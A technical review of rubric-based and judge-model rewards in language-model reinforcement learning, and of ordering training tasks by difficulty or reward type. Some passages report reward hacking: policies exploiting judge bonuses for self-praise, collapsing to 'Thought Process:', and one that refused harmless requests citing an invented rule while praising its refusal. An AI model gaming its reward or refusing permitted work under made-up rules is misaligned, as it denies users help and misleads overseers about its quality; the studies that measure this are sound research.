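Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one score from 1 to 10, which worked slightly better than adding up the criteria. They tested this version on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a benchmark of health questions with rubrics written by physicians. Their 7-billion-parameter model scored 35.9%, compared with 23.9% when the judge had no rubric and 31.7% when it had only the reference answer. The model scored 32.0% when the rubrics were written without a reference answer, so much of the benefit seems to come from the reference. In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and evaluation, so some of the gains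 could be specific to that judge.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) tested for this problem in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the same model on medical and science questions with either GPT-4o-mini or the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B as judge, then had three stronger models from different companies grade the results. At regular intervals, they measured the share (by weight) of the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit that all three stronger judges rejected. With GPT-4o-mini on medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%. HealthBench scores fit this pattern, since the model trained with the weaker judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

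The judge's errors fell into three groups of similar size. It counted a criterion with several requirements as met when the response satisfied only some of them, credited a claim that the response only implied, or accepted something that was merely on the right topic. The stronger judge made the same kinds of error about a seventh as often.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric leaves out something important. After training a model on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B, Mahmoud and colleagues used the three strong models to compare its responses with the original model's. They preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. Completeness rose by 1.07 points on a 7-point scale, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

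The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted material. Listing what a good answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues had found that removing the pitfall criteria didn't change their results, and suggested that language models are bad at writing such criteria. For training on open-ended questions, this imbalance is arguably a more serious problem than errors by the judge, because a better judge wouldn't fix it.

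These studies use models to measure the failings of other models, so the true quality of the responses remains uncertain. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of this problem by deliberately adding a known flaw to the reward. They added a bonus of 0.5 to the rubric score whenever a response had a certain feature, such as particular words, good wishes or self-praise, and used the score without the bonus to measure real quality. The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs, after 68 to 478 steps. It tended to do so sooner when good responses early in training already had the feature. Ordinary rubric training on health questions raised the model's HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, but with a bonus for self-praise the score fell to 36.1.

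In ordinary training, nobody knows the judge's biases in advance. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) therefore grades the same responses with both the training judge and a stronger judge every 20 steps and checks whether the gap between their scores widens. A constant bias in either judge would not widen the gap.

### Adding criteria during training

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, tried to make a rubric harder to exploit by changing it before the policy could fully adapt to it. They worked mainly on short fiction, with a 4-billion-parameter model. They used a frozen copy of the model from before training as the judge. This works only if a model can identify a better story more reliably than it can write one.

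Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. For each criterion in use, the judge compares every pair among the eight responses to a prompt, and a response's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. The newest criterion gets half the weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally. With four criteria, the weights are 1/2, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/6, and the judge makes 112 comparisons per prompt. The advantage is the weighted reward minus the group's average, and it is not divided by the standard deviation.

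The interval of 100 steps came from a test in which Motwani and colleagues trained models on one criterion for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but the overall quality of the stories peaked around step 100 and then declined.

The method was compared with a fixed rubric and with versions that had only one of its two new features. For fiction, the table gives the share of comparisons won against the original model. For health, it gives the improvement over the original model on HealthBench and on a subset whose criteria several doctors had validated.

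| Rubric | Scoring | Fiction, wins | HealthBench | Validated subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | One response at a time | 57.5% | +8.26% | +7.53% |
| Fixed | Pairwise | 69.6% | not reported | not reported |
| Growing | One response at a time | 55.7% | +13.40% | +23.87% |
| Growing | Pairwise | 73.9% | +14.60% | +25.38% |

Most of the gain in fiction comes from pairwise scoring, and most of the gain in health comes from the growing rubric. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, are easy enough to judge one response at a time. On HealthBench, the full method did slightly better than a rubric written for each question (+13.52%), although it used the same 13 general criteria throughout.

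Three random orders of the criteria won 73.9%, 79.6% and 81.0% of the fiction comparisons, and none did worse than the original order. The benefit therefore seems to come from introducing the criteria gradually rather than from their particular order. The method also preserved variety in the model's writing. The model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are, ended at 93% of its initial level, compared with 73% for the fixed rubric.

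Three professional annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons. This is good evidence that the gains were not limited to scores from judge models. But the annotators did not compare the method with a fixed rubric, so the evidence for its advantage over a fixed rubric comes only from judge models.

### Judge models and reward models

A judge model can also give an overall verdict without a rubric, either by scoring one response or by choosing between two. A reward model produces a score directly, and developers usually train it so that its scores r satisfy

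P(a person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores two points more than B, for example, the model predicts that 88% of people would prefer A.

Questions with known answers let us measure how often such verdicts are wrong. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards in *Checking the Checkers*. In one comparison on competition mathematics, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers and accepted no wrong ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Model-based verifiers tend to err by accepting wrong answers, though not all do. Some judges approved a response containing only a colon. In one training run against a judge with such a weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

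Reward hacking is harder to spot when the judge is better. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated GPT-OSS-120B's scores as ground truth and trained smaller judges to imitate them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately and others reasoned first. The researchers then trained policies against each judge and used GPT-OSS-120B to evaluate the results.

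Every policy trained against a judge that did not reason ended up with high scores from that judge and low scores from GPT-OSS-120B. A larger judge only delayed this, and neither a KL penalty nor giving the judge a rubric prevented it. Policies trained against the reasoning judges also scored well with GPT-OSS-120B, but one of them had learned to do so by refusing harmless requests, citing an invented rule that forbade them, and praising its own refusal. Liu and colleagues inspected more than 100 of its responses, and all of them followed this pattern.

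The trick also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative writing section of Arena-Hard, a benchmark where GPT-4.1 compares responses, this 8-billion-parameter policy scored 89.6%, higher than Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The problem was not apparent from the judges' accuracy on a fixed test set. The 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason agreed with GPT-OSS-120B slightly more closely (87.8, where 100 is perfect agreement) than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (85.9), yet the policies trained against them behaved quite differently.

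Pairwise comparisons don't always prevent exploitation, because they reward a trick if it beats every honest answer. Motwani and colleagues argue that comparisons are harder to exploit than scores, because a response has to beat others from the same improving policy. But Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with a pairwise reasoning judge, and it learned similar tricks, including adding requirements to the user's request that only its own response met. That policy scored 90.8% on creative writing.

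Using several judges helps less than their number suggests, since they often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judge models were worth only about two independent votes. This is a reason for some caution about the panel of three judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used. Human readers would notice an invented policy at once, but their judgments don't establish a single correct answer either. The three annotators who compared stories for Motwani and colleagues were unanimous in only 70.8% of cases.

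## Ordering tasks by difficulty and ordering them by type of reward

How developers score an answer need not depend on how hard the question is, so starting with checkable questions is different from starting with easy ones. Discussions of curricula often confuse the two. Most of the evidence on task order concerns difficulty, and we can't assume it also applies to ordering tasks by type of reward.

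### Three kinds of order

Ordering by difficulty means starting with questions the model usually gets right and moving on to ones it usually gets wrong. If p is the probability that the current policy answers a question correctly, the difficulty is 1 − p. Some studies instead use a measure that doesn't depend on the model, such as the number of steps in the solution.

Ordering by type of reward means starting with questions that a program can grade and moving on to questions that need a reference answer, a rubric or a judge model. Ordering by domain means training on one subject, such as mathematics, before another, such as medicine.

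Ordering tasks from easy to hard can give a different sequence from putting checkable tasks first. An olympiad problem with a single integer as its answer is checkable, so it would come early in a checkable-first curriculum, even though a small model may fail it in a thousand attempts. An easy-to-hard curriculum would instead start with a question like "How should I thank a neighbour who watered my plants?", which is open-ended but which almost any chat model answers well. Sorting by domain is different again, because mathematics includes both integer answers that a program can check and prose proofs that it can't.

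Strictly speaking, an open-ended question has no p, since no rule separates right answers from wrong ones. Developers can choose a judge and a passing score, then count how often the model passes, but the question's difficulty so measured depends partly on those choices.

A study can test two kinds of order at once. *mR3* (2025), on models that grade responses in many languages, compares random order, easy to hard, hard to easy, and English first. It also combines English first with each direction of difficulty. Easy to hard gave the best validation results. These experiments trained a grader rather than a policy, but the same design would work for ordering tasks by type of reward.

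### Why difficulty matters in GRPO

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every response gets the same reward. With rewards of 1 and 0 and G independent responses, the probability of such a group is

P(no signal) = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For p = 0.9 and G = 8, the share of groups that give no signal is 0.9^8 + 0.1^8, or about 43%. The formula is symmetric, so the share is the same for a question the model gets right 10% of the time. It is below 1% at p = 0.5 and 92% at p = 0.99. *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83.2% of groups give a signal when p is between 0.2 and 0.8. Sampling 16 responses instead of 8 would reduce the 43% to 19%, but would take twice the compute.

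Signal strength varies much less among groups with mixed results. *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) gives the sum of the absolute advantages in a group as 2G√(p(1 − p)), where p is now the share of right answers in that group. For eight responses, the sum is 8 when half are right and 5.3 when only one is. The main problem with very hard and very easy questions is therefore that most of their groups contribute nothing. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that developers can easily miss this because the loss and accuracy curves look normal.

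The formula for P(no signal) applies only to right-or-wrong rewards. A reward model would rarely give exactly the same score to all eight answers to the question about the neighbour, so nearly every group would give a signal, whether or not the differences in score reflected differences in quality. Ordering by difficulty therefore addresses a lack of signal that mainly affects checkable questions.

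### Why easy questions have to fade out

If hard questions give no signal at first, training can begin with easy ones. Parashar, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning from Easy to Hard Tasks Improves LLM Reasoning*, tested several ways of doing this under the name E2H Reasoner. They sorted training questions into four levels (trivial, easy, medium and hard) and trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO. The tasks included Blocksworld (planning how to rearrange stacks of blocks), Countdown (combining given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target) and MATH (competition problems).

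Their two schedules change the mix of levels gradually. The cosine schedule moves slowly from mostly trivial to mostly hard questions. The Gaussian schedule samples level k, numbered from 0 to 3, with a probability proportional to

exp(−(x − k)² / 2σ²), where x = 3 · (t/T)^β

t is the current step and T is the total number of steps. The centre x moves from the trivial level to the hard one, β sets its pace, and σ sets how many neighbouring levels stay in the mix. With β and σ both at 0.5, trivial questions make up about 0.01% of the mix halfway through training, compared with 25% under the cosine schedule.

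The table gives accuracy on hard questions.

| Training questions | Blocksworld | Countdown | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard only | 0.0% | 18.1% | 38.2% |
| All levels, equally mixed | 21.1% | 18.1% | 46.3% |
| One level at a time, easy to hard | 5.8% | 31.5% | 46.7% |
| Cosine schedule | 0.0% | 15.8% | 47.6% |
| Gaussian schedule, best of three settings | 32.9% | 41.0% | 48.7% |
| Gaussian schedule, worst of three settings | 2.0% | 17.1% | 46.7% |

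On Blocksworld, the untrained model solved 4% of the trivial problems and none of the others. Training on hard problems alone produced no improvement, while mixing in the easier levels in no particular order raised its accuracy to 21.1%. (Another table in the paper gives 26.3% for equal mixing.) Training on one level at a time did worse than mixing. Accuracy on trivial problems ended at 46%, compared with 98% for the mixture, so the model had probably lost some of what it learned first.

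Parashar and colleagues argue that the cosine schedule failed on Blocksworld for a different reason. If a model trains too long on trivial questions, it settles into short, simple patterns that earn rewards there but don't work on harder questions. The results fit this explanation. Over a whole run, the cosine schedule and equal mixing both draw a quarter of their questions from each level, so the two runs differ only in timing. Concentrating the trivial questions at the start reduced accuracy on hard problems from 21.1% to zero. On MATH, where the untrained model could already solve some questions at every level, the same schedule did slightly better than mixing.

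The evidence for the Gaussian schedule is weaker than its best scores suggest. The reported result is the best of three settings for each task, while equal mixing has no settings to tune. On Blocksworld, two of the three settings did worse than equal mixing. The schedule also changes how much the model trains on each difficulty level. With β and σ at 0.5, about 5% of all questions are trivial and 31% are hard, so some of the gain on Countdown may come from the different mix rather than the order. Training on the same questions in random order would test how much of the gain comes from the order.

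Parashar and colleagues also prove that a curriculum can need fewer samples than training directly on the hard task alone, provided that direct training is sufficiently harder. The theorem doesn't show whether a curriculum is better than a mixture of tasks, which is the choice developers usually face.

### Adjusting the difficulty during training

A fixed schedule may advance too fast for one model and too slowly for another. Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Finetuning via Adaptive Curriculum Learning*, introduced AdaRFT, which adjusts the difficulty to the model's recent rewards. Before training, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model attempts each problem 128 times, and the share of failures becomes the problem's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. Each training batch consists of the 1,024 problems closest to a target difficulty D, which then changes according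 to the batch's average reward R:

new D = clip(D + 50 · tanh(2 · (R − 0.5)), 0, 100)

D rises by about 27 points if the model gets 80% of a batch right, and does not change if it gets half right.

The case for aiming at 50% doesn't depend on GRPO. With right-or-wrong rewards and a KL penalty, the distance between the starting policy and the best possible one is at least p(1 − p)/2τ², where τ is the strength of the penalty. This lower bound is highest at p = 0.5, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that the model has the most to learn there. 50% also worked best in a separate test of different targets.

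Shi and colleagues trained two models with PPO for about 100 steps on each of three sets of 10,000 problems, one mostly hard, one mostly easy and one spread evenly across difficulty levels. The figures are average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Problems | Plain PPO | Fixed easy-to-hard schedule | AdaRFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mostly hard | 37.41% | 37.22% | 40.48% |
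| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Even | 37.20% | 37.27% | 41.11% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Mostly easy | 38.46% | 38.09% | 39.18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly hard | 44.17% | 45.54% | 46.83% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Even | 44.70% | 44.32% | 46.92% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mostly easy | 45.07% | 43.46% | 45.94% |

AdaRFT beat plain PPO by 0.7 to 3.9 percentage points. Accuracy typically fluctuated by about one point between evaluations, so the gains on the mostly easy sets could be noise. The fixed schedule clearly beat plain PPO in only one of the six cases. Shi and colleagues conclude that a curriculum helps less when the problems are already balanced, but the largest gain in their table is on the even set.

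Two studies from 2026 looked more closely at adaptive schedules. In *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far*, Li, Chen and Lu (2026) asked whether a model should stay with medium questions, where GRPO's signal is strongest, or move on to harder ones. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K, with eight responses per question and three random seeds. (A seed fixes the random choices in a run, so different seeds show how much results vary by chance.) In their staged version, the model learned only from questions in one range of difficulty at a time, starting with those it got right five to seven times out of eight. When progress stalled, training moved to a harder range.

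Standard GRPO scored 64.4% on the test questions. Training that stayed on medium questions, which the model got right three to five times out of eight, scored 64.5%, so a stronger signal at each step barely improved the final score. The staged version reached 65.9% while training on questions with two to four right answers, then fell to 64.1% after 100 more updates on questions with one to three. An easy-to-hard order fixed before training scored 65.2%, about half the staged version's peak gain over standard GRPO.

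These differences are small. The best result is 1.5 points above standard GRPO, or about 19 of the 1,319 test questions. The comparison favored the other methods in one respect, since they were scored by their best test result at any point in training, while the staged version's stopping point was chosen using separate questions. But the staged version also trained on a smaller pool, so the runs differ in more than their order.

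Li and colleagues also found that difficulty ratings go out of date quickly. They tracked 1,495 questions through a standard run, and only 56 of the 270 that started in the medium range were still there at the end. The overall ranking from easy to hard changed much less.

Pant, Tonmoy and Fu (2026), in *When Does Closed-Loop Curriculum Adaptation Help GRPO?*, made the Gaussian schedule adaptive. Every 100 steps, their method tests the model on 100 separate problems from each difficulty level. The schedule advances faster if the model does better than expected, and it brings back more problems from easier levels if accuracy on those levels has dropped. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Countdown with four responses per problem and compared average accuracy over four seeds.

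| Seed | Plain GRPO | Fixed Gaussian schedule | Adaptive schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 | 43.2% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| 43 | 47.0% | 41.9% | 58.9% |
| 44 | 7.7% | 19.2% | 25.1% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 34.3% | 39.9% |
| Mean | 26.4% | 35.0% | 42.4% |

The adaptive schedule did best with every seed, but its lead over the fixed one ranged from 1.3 to 17 points, and Pant and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. They had also used seed 42 to tune the method. The fixed schedule's advantage over plain GRPO comes entirely from the two seeds on which plain GRPO collapsed. On the other two, plain GRPO did slightly better on average. A study with a single seed could therefore have found the fixed schedule 5 points worse than plain GRPO or 27 points better.

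### When order makes little difference

Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent benefit from ordering tasks by difficulty. They used artificial arithmetic and logic problems whose difficulty they could set exactly, for example by the number of inference steps. They compared random order with four curricula, two easy to hard and two hard to easy, and gave each the same number of updates. The experiments covered six models with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters and used GRPO, PPO and supervised fine-tuning.

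In one GRPO experiment, Mordig and colleagues trained models on problems with one to five steps and then tested them on problems with at least eleven. The models improved about as much with random order as with an easy-to-hard order. Llama-3.2-1B improved from 3% to 27% with random order and to 28% with easy-to-hard order, and Llama-3.2-3B improved from 44% to 87% with both. The researchers did not test whether a curriculum speeds up learning or try adaptive schedules.

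One possible reason is that a mixture produces its own order. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, analysed a simplified transformer that must carry out L steps in sequence and gets a reward only for the right final result. If Δ measures how reliably the model chooses the right step, with 0 for a random choice and 1 for perfect reliability, then

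probability of success ≈ Δ^L

strength of the learning signal ∝ Δ^L · (1 − Δ)

The first formula leaves out a small term for lucky guesses. At Δ = 0.8, a problem with 5 steps gives a signal of about 0.07, while one with 45 steps gives less than 0.00001. The model therefore learns almost entirely from the short, easy problems at first, even though no one has scheduled the tasks. Learning from these problems raises Δ. By Δ = 0.98, the signal from the 5-step problem has fallen to about 0.018 and the signal from the 45-step problem has risen to 0.008. In the full theory Δ also depends on the length of the problem, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

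This works well only if the mixture has no large gaps in difficulty. If each level is only moderately harder than the last, the next level starts to give a signal before the current one stops. With large gaps, the theory predicts long periods without progress. Huang and colleagues tested this by training models on multiplication with GRPO. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct made no progress in 1,000 steps when every problem had five-digit numbers. When trained on a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, it learned one length after another and made some progress even on nine-digit problems. With only three, six and nine digits in the mixture, its success rate on nine-digit problems stayed at zero. The problems in these experiments differed in difficulty only by the length of the numbers, whereas hard questions in practice may also need knowledge that easy ones don't teach.

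The theory helps to reconcile the other results. When a mixture already includes many intermediate difficulty levels, a schedule adds little, as Mordig and colleagues found. On Blocksworld, where the untrained model failed on almost all problems, the largest improvement came from including easier problems, and the effect of a schedule depended heavily on its settings. Developers should probably first check that their data includes questions the model can sometimes solve, before working on the order.

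### What a study of reward type must hold fixed

Suppose a model trained on checkable questions and then on open-ended ones does better than a model trained on a mixture of both. If the checkable questions were also easier, the difference in difficulty could explain the gain. If they were about mathematics and the open-ended ones were about medicine, the difference in domain could explain it.

The best control is to use the same questions with both types of reward. For example, a model could answer medical exam questions with a full explanation, and researchers could score either the final answer with a rule or the explanation with a judge model. They would then train with the rule first, with the judge first, and with both mixed throughout. The questions' difficulty, domain and quality would be identical in all three runs. This requires an answer key for every question, which rules out most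 requests for advice. For those, researchers would have to match questions within a domain by how often an independent grader passes the model's answers. They should repeat the matching before the second stage, because the first stage changes which questions are hard.

Data quality needs a separate check whenever the questions differ. In their audit of software tasks, Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that flaws were most common in the tasks that looked hardest. A curriculum that puts such tasks last, or leaves them out, may improve results by avoiding flawed data rather than through its order.

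The amount of training also has to match. Each run should use every question equally often, with the same number of responses per question and the same total number of updates. Even then, one run may have many more groups of responses that provide no training signal, so researchers should report the share of such groups in each run. If the learning rate falls during training, as it did in Pant and colleagues' work, the first stage also gets larger updates. Running the stages in reverse with the same learning rates would show whether the result depends on which questions come first or only on having stages.

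Finally, every method needs the same number of tuning attempts, the same rule for choosing the final model and several random seeds. The gains that *Omni-Thinker* and Rui and colleagues report are harder to attribute to reward type because their task orders change several of these factors at once.

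## Experiments that train on checkable answers first

Three projects from 2025 trained a model on checkable tasks before other tasks and compared the result with joint training. In each project, the staged version scored higher on average. Two of the margins were only about two percentage points, and the experiments don't establish whether the order of the rewards caused the differences.

### Closed-ended medical questions first

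MedCCO, a method from Rui and colleagues, trains a model to answer questions about medical images from three public collections: VQA-RAD (the radiology questions that clinical trainees wrote for Lau and colleagues), SLAKE (X-rays, CT and MRI scans) and PathVQA (pathology images). Rui and colleagues started from the 3-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL, which takes both images and text as input.

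The first stage runs GRPO on 14,379 closed-ended questions, with a reward of 1 for an answer that exactly matches the key. The second stage continues on 12,996 open-ended questions, where the reward depends on overlap with a short reference answer. The model generates ten responses per question. Training makes one pass through the data and took about eight hours on four H100 GPUs.

In the joint-training run, both kinds of question appear in the same batch. Rui and colleagues average the updates for each kind separately and then weight each average by the other kind's share of the batch. If 60% of a batch is closed-ended, the closed-ended average gets a weight of 0.4. The full training set is 52.5% closed-ended, so the two weights should usually be close to equal.

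The table gives average accuracy on the three collections used in training ("in domain") and on five other medical benchmarks ("out of domain"). "Cleaned" means a larger model first revised open-ended questions that didn't fit their reference answers.

| Model | Training | In domain | Out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | None | 64.3% | 47.5% |
| 3B | Supervised fine-tuning | 80.3% | 47.3% |
| 3B | Joint, original data | 73.4% | 48.3% |
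| 3B | Joint, cleaned data | 75.9% | 51.4% |
| 3B | Closed-ended first, cleaned data | 77.6% | 51.9% |
| 7B | None | 68.1% | 48.5% |
| 7B | Supervised fine-tuning | 79.2% | 47.6% |
| 7B | Joint, original data | 73.6% | 51.8% |
| 7B | Joint, cleaned data | 77.5% | 53.0% |
| 7B | Closed-ended first, cleaned data | 79.5% | 54.2% |

With cleaned data, training on closed-ended questions first beat joint training by 2.0 points in domain and 1.2 points out of domain for the larger model, and by 1.7 and 0.5 points for the smaller one. The larger gains cited in the paper's text, such as 5.2 points out of domain for the 7B model, are relative to a separate run of plain GRPO.

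In most of these comparisons, cleaning the data improved accuracy more than changing the task order did. Under joint training, cleaning raised the 7B model's in-domain accuracy by 3.9 points, about twice the gain from the curriculum, and its out-of-domain accuracy by 1.2 points, the same as the curriculum. The effect was largest on SLAKE, where joint training on the original data lowered the model's accuracy from 71.6% to 67.8%, while joint training on the cleaned data raised it to 75.7%. SLAKE also contains the ambiguous question "How was the image taken?", so bad reference answers to open-ended questions may have made the model's closed-ended answers worse too.

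### What the medical comparison leaves out

The comparison between the curriculum and joint training appears to cover only closed-ended questions. Its scores for the 7B curriculum model on the three in-domain collections (76.3, 79.4 and 82.8) match the closed-ended scores in the paper's main results, which list open-ended scores separately (40.0, 65.7 and 29.6). The experiment therefore shows that a model can go through a second stage of open-ended training and still do slightly better on closed-ended questions than a jointly trained model. It doesn't show which method gives better open-ended answers.

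The advantage is uneven even on closed-ended questions. The 7B model gained 4.2 points on VQA-RAD and 3.7 on SLAKE but lost 1.9 on PathVQA. VQA-RAD has only a few hundred closed-ended test questions, so its gain is roughly ten more correct answers. PathVQA is by far the largest of the three collections, so averaging over questions instead of collections would probably put joint training slightly ahead in domain. The 3B model improved on all three.

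For open-ended questions, the main results compare MedCCO with the plain GRPO run.

| Collection | Untrained 7B model | Supervised fine-tuning | Plain GRPO | MedCCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD | 32.2 | 27.8 | 29.8 | 40.0 |
| SLAKE | 40.2 | 50.8 | 40.2 | 65.7 |
| PathVQA | 17.2 | 33.6 | 27.8 | 29.6 |
| Quilt-VQA (not used in training) | 29.0 | 8.9 | 28.4 | 39.3 |

The large gain on SLAKE is in scores that combine BLEU-1, ROUGE-1 and BERTScore, the same three measures that made up the training reward. A model can raise these scores by learning to answer "CT" instead of "This is a CT scan of the chest", without knowing any more about the image. According to the paper, the plain GRPO baseline was also trained on open-ended questions, yet on three of the four collections it scored no higher than the untrained model on the measures it was supposed to maximise. Something in that run probably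 prevented the open-ended reward from having much effect, so it is a weak baseline.

MedCCO also beat plain GRPO in a test of transfer between types of image. After training only on SLAKE's X-rays, it scored 92.7% on MRI scans and 72.5% on CT scans. This is some evidence that what the model learned wasn't specific to X-rays, but again the comparison doesn't include joint training.

The most important missing experiment is training on open-ended questions first and checkable ones second. Rui and colleagues attribute their gain partly to separating two conflicting kinds of reward, which this order would do just as well. They also describe the open-ended questions as harder, so their curriculum moves from easy to hard as well as from checkable to open-ended.

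### Four tasks and one judge

In *Omni-Thinker*, Li and colleagues did test a reversed order, and they chose the original order by measuring how training on each task affects the others. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four kinds of task:

- 12,000 mathematics problems, where a program checks whether the final answer is equivalent to the key
- roughly 12,000 programming problems with unit tests
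- 5,500 general knowledge questions, where the response must match the right answer's text exactly
- 6,650 creative writing conversations, where GPT-4.1-mini compares the response with a reference response and gives 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss

Li and colleagues had a language model write 15 distractors for each general question to make exact matching workable. The prompt lists all 16 options, and the policy has to write out the right one in full. A random guess earns the reward only about 6% of the time.

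Li and colleagues trained a second model on the same questions but had it give only the letter of its choice instead of writing out the answer. They tested both models on questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic and professional knowledge. When the questions asked for an answer in words, the model trained on full answers scored 51% and the one trained on letters scored 41%. The untrained model had scored 41.5%, so practice with letters apparently did almost nothing to help the model write answers itself. The model trained on letters was slightly better when the test also asked for a letter.

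Only creative writing is open-ended by this report's definition, so the curriculum has three checkable tasks followed by one scored by a judge model. The tasks also differ in subject.

### Measuring what each task does to the others

Backward transfer is the change in performance on one task caused by later training on another. Li and colleagues estimated it by training four separate models from the same starting point, each on a single task, and testing all of them on every task. If B(k → j) is the effect of training on task k on performance at task j, then

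B(k → j) = score on j after training on k − score on j before training

The July 2025 version of the paper, subtitled *Scaling Cross-Domain Generalization in LLMs via Multi-Task RL with Hybrid Rewards* (2025), gives these values in percentage points:

| Trained on | Effect on code | Effect on mathematics | Effect on general questions | Effect on writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | – | −1.82 | −0.73 | −2.56 |
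| Mathematics | +0.53 | – | −5.60 | 0.00 |
| General questions | +1.69 | −0.18 | – | −11.16 |
| Writing | +0.95 | +0.32 | +0.47 | – |
| Average effect | +1.06 | −0.56 | −1.95 | −4.57 |

(The code column seems to add up the changes on two benchmarks instead of averaging them. Halving it doesn't affect the order of the tasks.)

Some of these side effects are large. Training on mathematics alone lowered accuracy on general questions from 41.5% to 35.9%. Training on general questions alone lowered the win rate in creative writing from 74.2% to 63.0%, although the questions had nothing to do with writing style. Training on writing did no measurable harm to anything else. The writing run had no KL penalty, while the mathematics and general-question runs, which did the most damage, had the strongest (β = 0.04), so the penalty doesn't explain why training on writing was harmless.

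Li and colleagues train on the least vulnerable task first and the most vulnerable last. Ranked by average effect, the order is code, mathematics, general questions and then writing. Putting creative writing last protects it because no later training can weaken it.

### From pairs of tasks to a full order

The averages are only a rough guide, because a task is affected by later stages and not by earlier ones in the way that the matrix describes. To predict the outcome of a whole sequence from pairwise effects, a scheduler needs two assumptions. One is that training on a task brings it to the same level regardless of what came before. The other is that each later task then changes that level by the amount in the matrix, and that these changes add up. If S(j) is the score that training on task j alone produces, then

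final score on j = S(j) + sum of B(k → j) over every task k that comes after j

Adding this up over all tasks gives the total score. The S terms are the same for every order, so the best order is the one with the largest sum of B(k → j) over all pairs in which k comes after j. Mathematicians call this the linear ordering problem. Four tasks have only 24 possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million. No fast exact method is known for large cases, so a simple rule such as sorting by average effect becomes attractive.

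With only mathematics, general questions and writing, training in that order gives a total change of +0.61, while the other five orders all give negative totals. Performance on mathematics changes by −0.18 when the model trains on general questions and by +0.32 when it trains on writing, and performance on general questions changes by +0.47 when the model trains on writing.

| Order | Sum of effects | Total |
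|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, questions, writing | −0.18 + 0.32 + 0.47 | +0.61 |
| Questions, mathematics, writing | −5.60 + 0.47 + 0.32 | −4.81 |
| Questions, writing, mathematics | 0.47 − 5.60 + 0.00 | −5.13 |
| Mathematics, writing, questions | 0.32 − 0.18 − 11.16 | −11.02 |
| Writing, mathematics, questions | 0.00 − 11.16 − 0.18 | −11.34 |
| Writing, questions, mathematics | −11.16 + 0.00 − 5.60 | −16.76 |

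With code added, the best order is still the one Li and colleagues chose. It happens to put the better task first in every pair, so no other order can have a higher total.

But the matrix gives only limited support to a general rule of training on checkable tasks first. Switching the order of general questions and writing makes a difference of 11.6 points, while switching mathematics and writing makes a negligible difference of 0.3 points. Nearly all of the case for leaving writing until last comes from the harm done by one checkable task, the general questions. A different set of factual questions or a different answer format might have given a different result.

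### Results of the chosen order

Li and colleagues compared their curriculum with joint training and with model merging, which trains a separate model on each of the four tasks and then combines the models' parameters. The averages here give each type of task equal weight.

| Training | Code | Mathematics | General questions | Writing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.6 | 55.9 | 41.5 | 74.2 | 50.3 |
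| Model merging | 34.4 | 57.1 | 49.8 | 67.5 | 52.2 |
| Joint training | 32.1 | 58.2 | 48.8 | 83.0 | 55.5 |
| Code, mathematics, questions, writing | 35.4 | 59.6 | 52.2 | 84.2 | 57.8 |
| Writing, questions, mathematics, code | 32.7 | 58.2 | 22.6 | 75.0 | 47.1 |

The July version reports an average gain of 5.2% over joint training, and a later version reports 6.2%. The 5.2% is an average of relative gains, in which a rise from 32.1 to 35.4 in code counts as 10%. The average gain in percentage points is 2.3. The average relative gain over model merging, 9.1%, comes mostly from creative writing, where merging did worse than no training.

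The curriculum also scored higher than single-task training in mathematics (59.6 against 56.9), general questions (52.2 against 51.3) and writing (84.2 against 78.3). The single-task model did slightly better only in code, where it scored 36.1. So in this experiment one model could learn all four tasks with little loss on any of them.

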